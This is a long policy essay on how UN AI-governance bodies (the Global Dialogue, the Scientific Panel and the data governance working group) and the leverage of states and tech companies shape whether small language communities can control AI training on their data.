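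Other counts are higher than the official one. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance at over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries, and the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung puts it at around 4,000. These totals may include people who came mainly for two other large digital conferences held in Geneva that week. The co-chairs' figures are the safest to use because the co-chairs ran the event and had time to check. None of the counts shows how many participants spoke for a language community.

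The programme had high-level plenary segments for governments and separate exchanges with other stakeholders, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. States and organisations could also apply to co-chair one of four thematic discussions. Language was on the agenda only as part of the first theme, which covered the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

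Aneja and Gupta (2026), of Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions in the consultation before the meeting came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group. They credit the co-chairs for this breadth. They also point out that the UN has no authority to turn the discussions into enforceable commitments, and that the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, either stayed away or played a marginal role.

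At the 8 July meeting, several civil-society organisations complained more bluntly that they had had no chance to engage, and some described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Participants wanted to know how the organisers selected contributors and what happened to the comments they received. One working group noted that the people whose data AI systems use were largely absent. The participants follow UN processes closely enough to be in Geneva the day after the Dialogue, so speakers of a small language with no contacts in those processes probably found it even harder to take part.

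An equal seat also matters less at a meeting that takes no decisions. Tammsaar hopes the Dialogue will produce coalitions that carry the work forward. That could well happen, but a language community would first have to meet possible partners.

### How the UN chose the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel's 40 members write an annual report on what research shows about the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report doesn't prescribe policy, but it can influence what governments discuss. The Geneva meeting opened with a presentation of the panel's preliminary report.

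The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025, and Secretary-General António Guterres issued an open call for candidates in October. He chose 40 from more than 2,600 and announced the names on 4 February 2026. The Assembly then voted on the list as a whole, so states could not reject individual experts. It approved the 40 for three-year terms by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

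The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one expert, who it said was nominated by Russia and had close links with Russian state institutions. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, which is supposed to protect their independence, but governments still care who they are.

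No published account of the appointment mentions a member nominated by an Indigenous or language body. IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN meetings, describes the list as balanced by geography and gender but does not mention language. The 40 members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. They almost certainly speak dozens of languages between them, and at least one may well come from a small language community. But they serve in a personal capacity, so no community can hold them to account or replace them.

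### The working group on data governance

The UN working group on data governance has the mandate closest to language data, but it gets much less attention. In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy adopted in 2024, UN member states asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to form the group and to report to the General Assembly. The group may make recommendations on principles, compatibility between data systems, data flows across borders, and "considerations of sharing the benefits of data" (IISD, 2025).

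States hold 27 of the working group's 54 seats, business eight, civil society eight, academia seven and the technical community four. UNCTAD, the UN trade body that hosts the commission, lists the members on its page *Working group on data governance at all levels*. Microsoft, Alibaba, the online retailer Zalando and the International Chamber of Commerce each have someone in a business seat. No Indigenous organisation or language body has a seat, although French has an organisation among the observers, the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie. Six of the seven academics work at institutions in the United States or western Europe, and the seventh in China.

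The group is still unusually open for a UN body because its non-state members have the same standing as governments. For example, IT for Change, an Indian organisation that campaigns for collective rights in data, has equal standing with the government of China.

#### How the group decides

The members spent their first two meetings on procedure. At the first, in May 2025, many wanted the report to record disagreements if they couldn't reach consensus. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the United States insisted that even a summary of dissent needed everyone's approval. It also wanted the group to share information and build capacity, and not to work on universal principles.

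Members settled on a compromise in July 2025, recorded in UN CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025). They first try to agree on a text. If they can't, they try to agree on a description of their differences. If that fails too, the chair writes a balanced note on their views for the report, and members may comment on it. The note cannot present either side as a majority or a minority.

The group's members call this "modified consensus". One of them, Nick Ashton-Hart of the consultancy APCO Worldwide, defended it in Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025), arguing that no one can veto the whole report and that readers will find the disagreements in context instead of in an annex. Modified consensus improves on ordinary UN consensus, which often ends in deadlock or in wording so vague that nobody objects.

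A lone objector can't block the report but can hide the size of the majority. If 53 members wanted companies to share their earnings with the communities that supplied the data, and one member refused, the General Assembly would learn from the chair's note only that views differed. This matters most to weak parties, because showing that almost everyone agrees with them is one of the few advantages they might have.

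#### Has the report reached the General Assembly?

The group's deadline is the General Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026 and lasts a year. The group's sixth meeting was originally planned for April 2026. It was moved to June, when members were due to discuss a first full version of the report, or "zero draft", according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* announced another meeting to prepare the report on 4 and 5 November, well after the session's opening. No final report seems to be public yet.

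More is known about the drafting of the part on benefits, which Brazil's government and Ashton-Hart led. In September 2025 the secretariat summarised 23 contributions for the group. It took a broad view of "benefits", including social, cultural and environmental ones as well as money, and called for more research on who gains from data-driven innovation. A broad definition can help language communities, since many care more about keeping a language alive than about fees. But it also lets a company count a free app as the benefit it provides in return.

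Several participants have asked for much more:

- The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, where the group's non-state vice-chair Claire Melamed works, wants collective bodies that can negotiate access to data, and payment for "source communities" as well as for large rights holders. It also wants the group to consider when communities may refuse to release data.
- South Centre's *SC Input to UN CSTD WG on Data Governance Track 3* (2026), from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, suggests mandatory benefit-sharing when data crosses borders and someone makes money from it. It also suggests compulsory disclosure of where data came from and whether people consented.
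- IT for Change (2026) wants the group to recognise collective rights in data, including rights to representation and a share of the benefits.
- Data Privacy Brasil, an observer, asked in its comments on the zero draft for support for data commons and cooperatives. Without deliberate rules, it argues, the value goes to places that already have the money and the infrastructure, while others remain sources of data.

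Any of these proposals would help answer Te Hiku Media's complaint about Whisper. But they come from people who want them in the report, and the mandate asks only for "considerations". Given the American position on what the group is for, the final text will probably be weaker. The Global Partnership quotes one line of the zero draft, on AI's dependence on the provenance of data and on transparency. If that line survives, campaigners could cite it when they ask companies to disclose their sources, though it creates no duty to do so.

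### What stops a language community from taking part

Suppose some Suba speakers in Kenya want a UN text to include one sentence saying that companies should ask a language community before training AI on recordings of its language. They have an interest in this because a Bible publisher controls the Suba recordings described earlier. They would face several obstacles.

#### They need a state

Only states can vote in the General Assembly, so the Suba speakers have to persuade a government to propose their sentence. Kenya is the natural choice, but its foreign ministry would have to use time and goodwill that it could otherwise put toward its other aims in the same talks. Kenya is also not among the seven African states in the data governance group. Neighbouring Tanzania is a member and helps lead the group's work on principles, but its diplomats have little reason to put a Kenyan minority's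 request ahead of their own country's.

The non-state seats are only a limited alternative because organisations had to apply for them when the UN formed the group, and no new language body can join now.

#### They need an organisation that the UN recognises

People who don't work for a government need accreditation to follow most UN talks in person. The usual kind is consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). Applicants must be organisations that have a constitution and have normally been registered for at least two years. A language community has no constitution or registration, so some of its members would first have to found an association. Other speakers might then dispute the association's right to speak for them.

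A committee of 19 states examines applications for UN consultative status, and any one of them can delay a decision by asking more questions. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about fifteen years for the status while India kept sending it questions. A group in conflict with its own government will therefore probably find it hardest to get in, although it has the most reason to want a voice of its own. Data Privacy Brasil, which has professional staff and a long record of work on international processes, obtained the status only in 2026.

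The data governance group's terms of reference limit observers to international organisations and accredited bodies, but Digital Watch reports that individuals can also register, and that the secretariat has emailed drafts to everyone who did. The Suba speakers could probably listen and might get to comment, but they would still have no part in the consensus.

#### They need one of six languages, and in practice English

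The UN's official languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. According to Rahimi-Midani, nearly three billion people speak, read and write none of them, and informal consultations often have no interpretation. That is a serious gap, because much of the bargaining over wording happens in these consultations. UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* lists English as the meeting's only language.

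The need to follow the debate in English affects whom a community can send, although many Suba speakers learned English at school and could take part. An elder who knows Suba best may be unable to follow the debate, while a graduate in Nairobi who can follow it may have less authority at home.

Ambassador López acknowledged at the 8 July meeting that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing from the Dialogue, partly because of language barriers. López thought the earlier regional dialogues had worked especially well for that reason, and urged stakeholders to organise deliberately to include the missing groups next time. The admission was unusually frank for someone who had just chaired the event, but the proposal leaves much of the work to the groups least able to take it on.

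Rahimi-Midani suggests using AI translation in informal talks, with countries supplying the data to train it. This would probably work well for Telugu today, but Suba has far less text to train on, and its speakers would have to hand over the data they came to negotiate about.

#### They need money, visas and time

The data governance group scheduled eight two-day meetings in Geneva between May 2025 and November 2026. Attending them all in person would have required eight trips, and a Kenyan would have needed a Swiss visa. Tammsaar mentioned efforts to pay for people who couldn't afford to travel to the Global Dialogue, and also acknowledged criticism that the event had not been able to accommodate every member state. If there wasn't room for all the governments, small communities were unlikely to get priority.

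The next Global Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, so most foreigners attending will need American visas. Under a 1947 agreement with the UN, the United States must let in people whom the UN invites and representatives of organisations with ECOSOC consultative status, though delays and refusals happen. Consultative status can therefore help an organisation's representatives get visas as well as badges.

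Remote access removes travel costs but not the other obstacles to taking part. A session that runs from 10am to 6pm in Geneva in November runs from 10pm to 6am in New Zealand. The work also continues between meetings, in four overlapping tracks with their own questionnaires and deadlines. Renata Ávila, who helped lead one of the tracks for the Open Knowledge Foundation, warned that a process this complex may disadvantage developing countries and non-state participants, who have the most at stake and are least equipped to follow it. A large company can assign an employee to each track, while the Suba speakers would be following the tracks after work.

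The UN already has experts on the subject. Its Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples wrote *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a study that covers consent and the effects of AI. But the mechanism advises the Human Rights Council and has no seat in the data governance group. It also covers only Indigenous peoples, so it would not help Telugu speakers.

#### Their state may not want what they want

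Even a community that overcomes these obstacles needs governments to adopt the wording it proposes, and its own government may have neglected its language for decades. At the UN, Nigeria's government represents speakers of hundreds of languages that it does not officially recognise. Turkey's government represents millions of Kurdish speakers, although the country's constitution forbids schools to teach any language except Turkish as a mother tongue. Neither government needs to consult those speakers before taking a position on language data.

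A friendlier government can have a conflict of interest too. Kenya has good reasons to want a strong AI industry, and Kenyan start-ups need recordings in Kenyan languages. Its diplomats might gladly support a rule that makes American companies ask the Kenyan government for permission. But the Suba speakers wanted companies to ask them, and a rule requiring that would also apply to firms in Nairobi.

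## What leverage do states have?

If Kenya's government proposed that companies should ask a language community before training AI on recordings of its language, American companies would have little reason to comply unless Kenya could offer them something or take something away. States can do this with chips, access to their markets, trade agreements and money. They can also vote, or refuse to take part. Kenya has one vote at the UN, the same as the United States, but it has far fewer chips, a much smaller market, much less bargaining power in trade agreements and much less money.

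### Computing power and chips

The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Companies in the United States and China also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

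The research group Epoch AI published the same percentages in April 2025, from a sample that it thought covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The split is rough, so it may have shifted since then, though probably not enough to change which two countries lead. Epoch also found that companies, not governments, owned about 80% of the capacity in its sample.

The American government has leverage over computing power mainly because it controls chip exports. Advanced AI chips depend on American designs, software or tools, and the government claims legal authority over them even when they are made in Taiwan. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy essentially none. The rest, including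 India and Kenya, faced limits on how many they could import.

The Trump administration dropped the chip export rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, and chose to bargain with governments one at a time. That same week it announced plans for a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. A government that has to negotiate for chips has good reason not to quarrel with Washington over much smaller matters, such as permission to record the Suba language.

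A few other countries have comparable leverage because they control something that chipmakers need. The Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced tighter export controls on these metals, then suspended the controls for a year after its president met President Trump. The United States suspended some of its own export restrictions in return.

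Companies also need language data, but a government can't use it as leverage in the same way. China can stop a shipment of rare earths at the port, but Kenya can't stop a company from using Swahili web pages it copied years ago.

### Access to a market

The European Union has about 450 million consumers, and a company that breaks its rules can lose access to them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, wherever a company trained them. It can demand documents, test a model, and make the company restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

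The AI Act is the closest any large market has come to making companies open their training data. Companies must publish a summary of what they trained on. In the Commission's template, they list the internet domains from which they scraped the most content, generally the top 10% by size. A news site in a small language is unlikely to be among them. Companies also publish the summary after they have taken the data, and it gives speakers no right to refuse.

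A company may decide that a market isn't worth the trouble of following its rules. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its upcoming models that handle images as well as text, because it found the rules unpredictable. The EU could bear the loss because other companies wanted its customers. A country with a few million internet users that copied the AI Act might get fewer products.

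India, with more than 1.4 billion people, has more leverage. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in August 2025 that India was the company's second-largest market. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed using that leverage to make AI developers pay royalties to copyright holders. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully obtained, and copyright holders could not refuse to let their work be used. A Telugu novelist might earn royalties, but Telugu speakers who hold no copyrights would get nothing.

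India also hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which let it set the agenda while the summit lasted. At the summit, on 20 February, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinate supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. India had not been among the first signatories two months earlier. Membership should make it easier for India to get chips and investment. Earlier in February, India and the United States had published a framework for a trade deal that included work towards rules on digital trade.

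At the G20 summit in Osaka in 2019, India refused to sign a declaration promoting the free flow of data across borders, and its diplomats described data as a new form of wealth. India could still refuse such rules, but it would have more to lose because it now wants chips and lower tariffs from the United States.

### Trade agreements

Canada had planned to collect a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would scrap it. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, so the threat was serious. Kenya would be unlikely to withstand similar pressure for longer than Canada did.

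The United States has since written similar concessions into trade agreements, including two it signed with Malaysia and Cambodia on 26 October 2025. Clauses like those in the Malaysian agreement could limit what a government can demand for its language communities.

| Subject | What Malaysia promised | What becomes hard to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows | To let data cross borders for business, with appropriate protections | That companies keep recordings in the country, or get the state's permission to send them abroad |
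| Digital taxes | Not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, in law or in fact | A special tax on large AI companies to pay for language work, if nearly all of them are American |
| Source code | Not to make access to source code or other proprietary knowledge a condition of doing business | Inspection of a company's system before it may sell there |
| National fund | Not to make American cloud and social media companies pay part of their local revenue into a domestic fund | Benefit-sharing through a fund of that kind |

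The clause on source code does not mention training data, which is distinct from source code. But a company could argue that its training collection is "proprietary knowledge", and a small country might not want to contest that against the United States. The clause on data flows leaves more room for regulation. A law requiring everyone, Malaysian or foreign, to get a community's consent before recording its speech would probably be compatible with it, but would not affect recordings already on servers in the United States.

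Indonesia, where people speak more than 700 languages, also stayed out of the Osaka declaration in 2019. In July 2025 it agreed to recognise American data protection as adequate, so that companies could move personal data to the United States. In return, the United States cut a threatened tariff from 32% to 19%. The two countries signed a full agreement in February 2026. They negotiated over tariffs and market access, but the deal may restrict what later Indonesian governments can do about language data.

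The tariff threat behind these deals has weakened somewhat. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law the administration had used for many of its tariffs did not authorise them. But Washington has other legal grounds for tariffs, so its partners still have reason to be careful.

### Money

Governments can also use money as leverage, by providing or withdrawing it. Under the current scale, the United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget and China 20%. In July 2025 the United States, which had been providing about 8% of UNESCO's budget, announced that it would leave the agency at the end of 2026. UNESCO's draft roadmap on multilingualism would let language communities decide how others use their data. The agency will now have less money for this kind of work, so the United States can make the roadmap harder to carry out without arguing against it.

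The same month, President Trump ordered officials to help American companies export complete packages of chips, models and applications, with government financing available. A country that accepts a package gets working AI sooner but becomes more dependent on the suppliers, and so less able to make demands of them later.

Sums far smaller than the price of a data centre can affect who negotiates. Zambia abstained in the UN vote of November 2026 because nobody had secured money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A poor country may be unable to attend if it can't afford its delegation's plane tickets to New York.

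### China's open models and proposals

China's government has less control over chips than the American government, but Chinese companies give away AI models, which gives other countries better alternatives when they negotiate. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and many of Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it on their own computers. Singapore's national AI programme, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages, had used models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it released a model built on Qwen.

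If an American company raises its prices or withdraws, a developer in Nairobi can switch to a Chinese open-weight model such as Qwen. This weakens American leverage and gives China some influence, because developers who adapt one Qwen model will want the next. But China could not restrict open weights as it restricts rare earth exports, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

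Speakers can't tell from open weights whose text or speech a company used. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has released the full training data for its open-weight models. If a Chinese company scraped Māori or Suba, those communities would have the same complaint against it as against OpenAI.

China's diplomats have argued that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. In 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, which passed with American support. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". Fu also used the occasion to attack planned American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

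*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes a further proposal from October 2026, the "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for regulation centred on the UN and more cooperation with developing countries on open-source AI. Mills argues that China is exploiting a real gap. A UN advisory body had found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly developing countries, took no part in any of seven major initiatives on AI governance. Closing this gap benefits China, which would have many more supporters at the UN than in the G7, but it also benefits the 118 countries, whatever China's motives are.

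### The ability to stay out

The United States can refuse to join an agreement with little harm to itself. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration. The summit went ahead, and the refusal did not deprive American companies of anything they needed.

Later that year the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Its delegation warned of a path towards "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia cast the other votes against the resolution. In February 2026 the United States also opposed the appointment of the Scientific Panel, as AP (2026) reported.

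An American refusal to sign is effective because an agreement on AI companies means much less without the country where most of the leading ones are based. A refusal by Zambia would hardly affect those companies. Other governments may weaken a text in the hope of getting American support and still not get it.

Even a powerful country loses some influence by staying out of negotiations, because the remaining states can write the text without it. American diplomats seem to take that risk seriously, since they have stayed in the UN working group on data governance and tried to keep its goals narrow.

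### The vote of November 2026

Developing countries at the UN coordinate mainly through the Group of 77, which was founded by 77 countries in 1964 and now has more than 130 members. If they vote together, they outnumber all other states by about two to one, but they split when voting on AI in November 2026.

Russia, not the Group, proposed the draft resolution. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). It went to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The draft supported the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly had created in August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*), and affirmed the UN's central coordinating role in discussions of AI's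 non-military uses.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes, which relied on the UN's press release of 25 November. Most accounts date the vote to 25 November, but Коммерсантъ had published the result before midnight on 24 November, New York time. The Russian accounts also give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade text at the same meeting, so someone may have copied the number from one vote to the other.

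The difference barely affects the arithmetic:

- **Votes for or against:** 79 of 136, or 58%. The Assembly ignores abstentions when it counts a majority, so this was enough.
- **All recorded positions:** 79 of 183, or 43%. With 42 abstentions it would be 44%.
- **All member states:** 79 of 193, or 41%.

The draft therefore passed comfortably without the support of most of the world's governments. An ordinary resolution on development doesn't need the two-thirds majority that the Assembly requires on certain important questions, such as its budget. With 57 votes against, a two-thirds majority would have required 114 votes in favour.

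#### Who voted how, and why

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Britain cited the lack of consensus. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft. If all 27 EU members voted together, these countries account for 36 of the 57 votes against.

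Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave a different explanation. In *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he claimed that Western governments used pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology and on development aid. Cuba argued more broadly that developing countries need a meaningful role in making AI and setting its rules.

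The Western objections were probably more than pretexts. In *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, Chumakov himself says critics objected that the draft created parallel negotiations, quoted the Global Dialogue's co-chairs selectively and paid too much attention to open-source technology. Russia says it removed the most contentious passages. Mexico, which voted in favour, still asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. But countries content with the present distribution of technology also have an interest in finding procedural faults, so Chumakov may be partly right.

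Developing countries could have supplied far more than the 79 votes in favour. Russia, Belarus and Mexico are not members of the Group of 77, so at most 76 of the votes came from the group. Well over 50 of its members therefore abstained, voted against or didn't vote. At the same meeting the trade text passed by 134 votes to three, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against. Many governments that supported the trade text evidently did not want to support the one on AI. Russia's sponsorship may explain part of the difference, as some governments avoid Russian drafts because of the war in Ukraine.

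The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. Mills, writing on 2 December, described only the committee's approval, and no later vote has been reported. The Assembly usually approves what its committees send it because the same states vote in both.

### Why a majority cannot open a company's training data

A larger majority would have given the draft more political weight but no more legal force. Suppose the Assembly had voted 192 to one that AI companies must publish the sources of their language data and show that the speakers agreed to its use. The resolution would still be a recommendation to governments. Before it affected a company, some government would have to turn it into law, give an agency the power to enforce it, and have leverage over the company.

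The United States could do all three for the many leading companies based there, but it would cast the only vote against. Kenya could pass the law, and its regulator could fine the company's local subsidiary, if it had one, or block the product. The company would then compare the cost of disclosure with the value of its Kenyan customers. If it worried that other countries would make the same demand, it might well leave Kenya to discourage them.

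Even a company that complied might leave out information, and most governments couldn't tell. The Scientific Panel's report finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. They depend on systems that they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". According to AP, Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would help states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity. Better information may help diplomats ask the right questions, but it doesn't oblige companies to answer them.

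A majority can still create and fund UN bodies, as it did with the panel and the Dialogue. It can also agree on wording that governments then copy into their own laws. If the 79 states that supported Russia's draft all passed the same disclosure law, a company would find it much harder to leave than if Kenya acted alone. They would not need a UN resolution to do this, although a UN meeting is a convenient place to arrange it. No group of developing countries has yet passed such a law together.

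### Did governments bargain for languages?

Governments have mostly used their leverage to get chips, investment and access to markets. The United States used tariffs to protect its companies from taxes and from demands for source code. Indonesia accepted terms on data in exchange for a lower tariff. India joined a supply-chain group. China paused its rare-earth controls in exchange for a pause in American restrictions. None of these bargains required a company to get a language community's consent.

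According to РАПСИ, the aims of Russia's draft include preserving cultural and linguistic diversity, along with technology transfer, digital sovereignty and narrowing the digital divide. But РАПСИ's summary doesn't mention asking speakers for consent or paying them. Digital sovereignty could even work against speakers, since it normally means that a state controls the data in its territory. A Suba speaker's recordings could pass from a Bible publisher to a ministry in Nairobi without either one asking the speaker.

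Several governments that want more control over AI also have poor records with their own minorities. Since 2020, China has made schools in Inner Mongolia switch several subjects from Mongolian to Mandarin. A rule that let China bargain for speakers of all the languages in China would give Mongolian speakers little protection.

The best defence of these priorities is that chips and investment help language communities too. Makerere University can't train a speech model without computers, however good its recordings are. Some governments also spend money on languages at home. India's Bhashini programme, which began in 2022, supports translation and speech technology in the 22 languages listed in the country's constitution, including Telugu. The programme probably helps most Telugu speakers more today than a sentence in a UN resolution would.

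But Bhashini also shows that some languages can be left out when a state chooses which ones to help. India's 2011 census counted 99 languages with at least 10,000 speakers each that the constitution does not list. Their speakers have to persuade the Indian government to fund these languages before they can hope it will bargain for them abroad.

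## What leverage do internet companies have?

Companies own most of what governments bargain for. They build the data centres, buy the chips and decide which languages their products support. They also influence what governments ask for in the UN General Assembly, although they have no vote there. Much of this influence requires no threats.

### Investment that governments compete for

In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, announced a $1 billion package for Kenya that included a data centre and work on AI models in Swahili. If Kenya's government then considered a law requiring companies to ask a language community before training on its recordings, officials would know that Microsoft could put its next data centre in Rwanda or Ghana. They might well drop the idea before showing a draft to anyone outside the ministry.

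A company has the most leverage before it builds. It can't move a finished data centre, so the host government is then better placed to change the terms. The economist Raymond Vernon described this reversal in 1971 as the "obsolescing bargain", with mines and oil wells in mind. The pattern probably applies less well to data centres, which need new chips every few years. A government that wants the site to stay useful has to keep the company willing to invest.

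### Knowledge that officials lack

When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of how it built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. An official who wants to know how much Telugu text went into such a model has to ask the company. The European Commission can demand an answer, but most governments can't. If a company tells those governments that a rule on language data would be unworkable, they have no records of their own to check the claim against.

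Governments also turn to companies for advice. A UN advisory body of about forty experts proposed the forums that became the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. One of its two co-chairs was James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and its members included executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Even with these members, the body's final report in 2024 called for common standards on where training data comes from. But language communities had no comparable way to put their concerns into the draft.

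Company heads continue to get seats on global AI bodies. Mukesh Ambani, who runs the Indian conglomerate Reliance, joined the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Mukesh Ambani, Sunil Mittal Join Global AI Commission*. The commission brings technology leaders and policymakers together to discuss responsible AI. Reliance plans to offer AI services in 22 languages, so Ambani has a commercial interest in any rule on language data.

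Secondments, in which a company lends staff to a government, work in a similar way. The US Tech Force, which the government announced in December 2025, lets companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI nominate employees for a period of public service. Governments badly need technical skills, but an engineer who expects to return to Microsoft may hesitate to recommend rules that would hurt the company.

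### Lobbying, and what it has changed

The EU has unusually good figures on lobbying because companies declare their lobbying budgets in a public register. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* puts the digital sector's spending at a record €151 million a year in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. It also estimates that there are 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. Between January and June 2025, companies reported 378 meetings, or about three every working day. Of these, 146 were with the Commission and the rest were with members of Parliament, and AI rules were often on the agenda. Ten organisations accounted for €49 million of the spending, according to Euronews (2025).

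LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) counts only the 173 companies and associations that each declare at least €1 million in lobbying spending. Together they spend €381.75 million a year. Large technology companies account for €73 million of that, nearly 60% more than in 2020 and more than any other industry, according to Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million*. Meta spends €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million.

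Campaign groups compiled these totals from the companies' own declarations. The totals measure the companies' effort and don't show what it achieved. The UN has no comparable register, so nobody can produce such figures for New York or Geneva.

The drafting of the EU's AI Act offers better evidence that lobbying gets results. Some early proposals would have treated general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk", which brings strict duties on testing and oversight. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The text Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the wording OpenAI had objected to, as TIME reported that month from documents it obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

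Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the result. The companies did not get everything they wanted, because Parliament's text also added a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, which led to the public summaries that the AI Act now requires.

A more recent case, the Digital Omnibus, is harder to judge. The European Commission proposed this package in November 2025, and it would loosen several digital laws. One change would confirm that companies can train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object. Recordings of identifiable speakers are personal data, so the change could affect many speakers in Europe.

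Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reviewed the EU's Digital Omnibus package article by article and concluded that large technology companies had shaped it. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU: 'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging* (2026) lists this as an allegation, and the centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others, to respond. The similarity between the package and the companies' lobbying suggests influence but doesn't prove it. The Commission had other reasons to cut rules, including a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued that regulation was holding European companies back.

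### The New Delhi pledges

On 19 February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, India's IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by AI companies. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, adds Amazon and the Canadian company Cohere. Neither list includes a Chinese company.

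In the first pledge, the companies promise that by the next summit they will publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems. In the second, they promise to improve how they test those systems in under-represented languages and cultures. The Indian ministry's wording gives them flexibility over tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

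#### What the language pledge promises

The hardest part of testing a model in another language is choosing the questions. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) points out that a health test translated from English may miss what Indian patients want to know about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries. The paper favors tests like Samiksha, which Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers, who know what words patients use.

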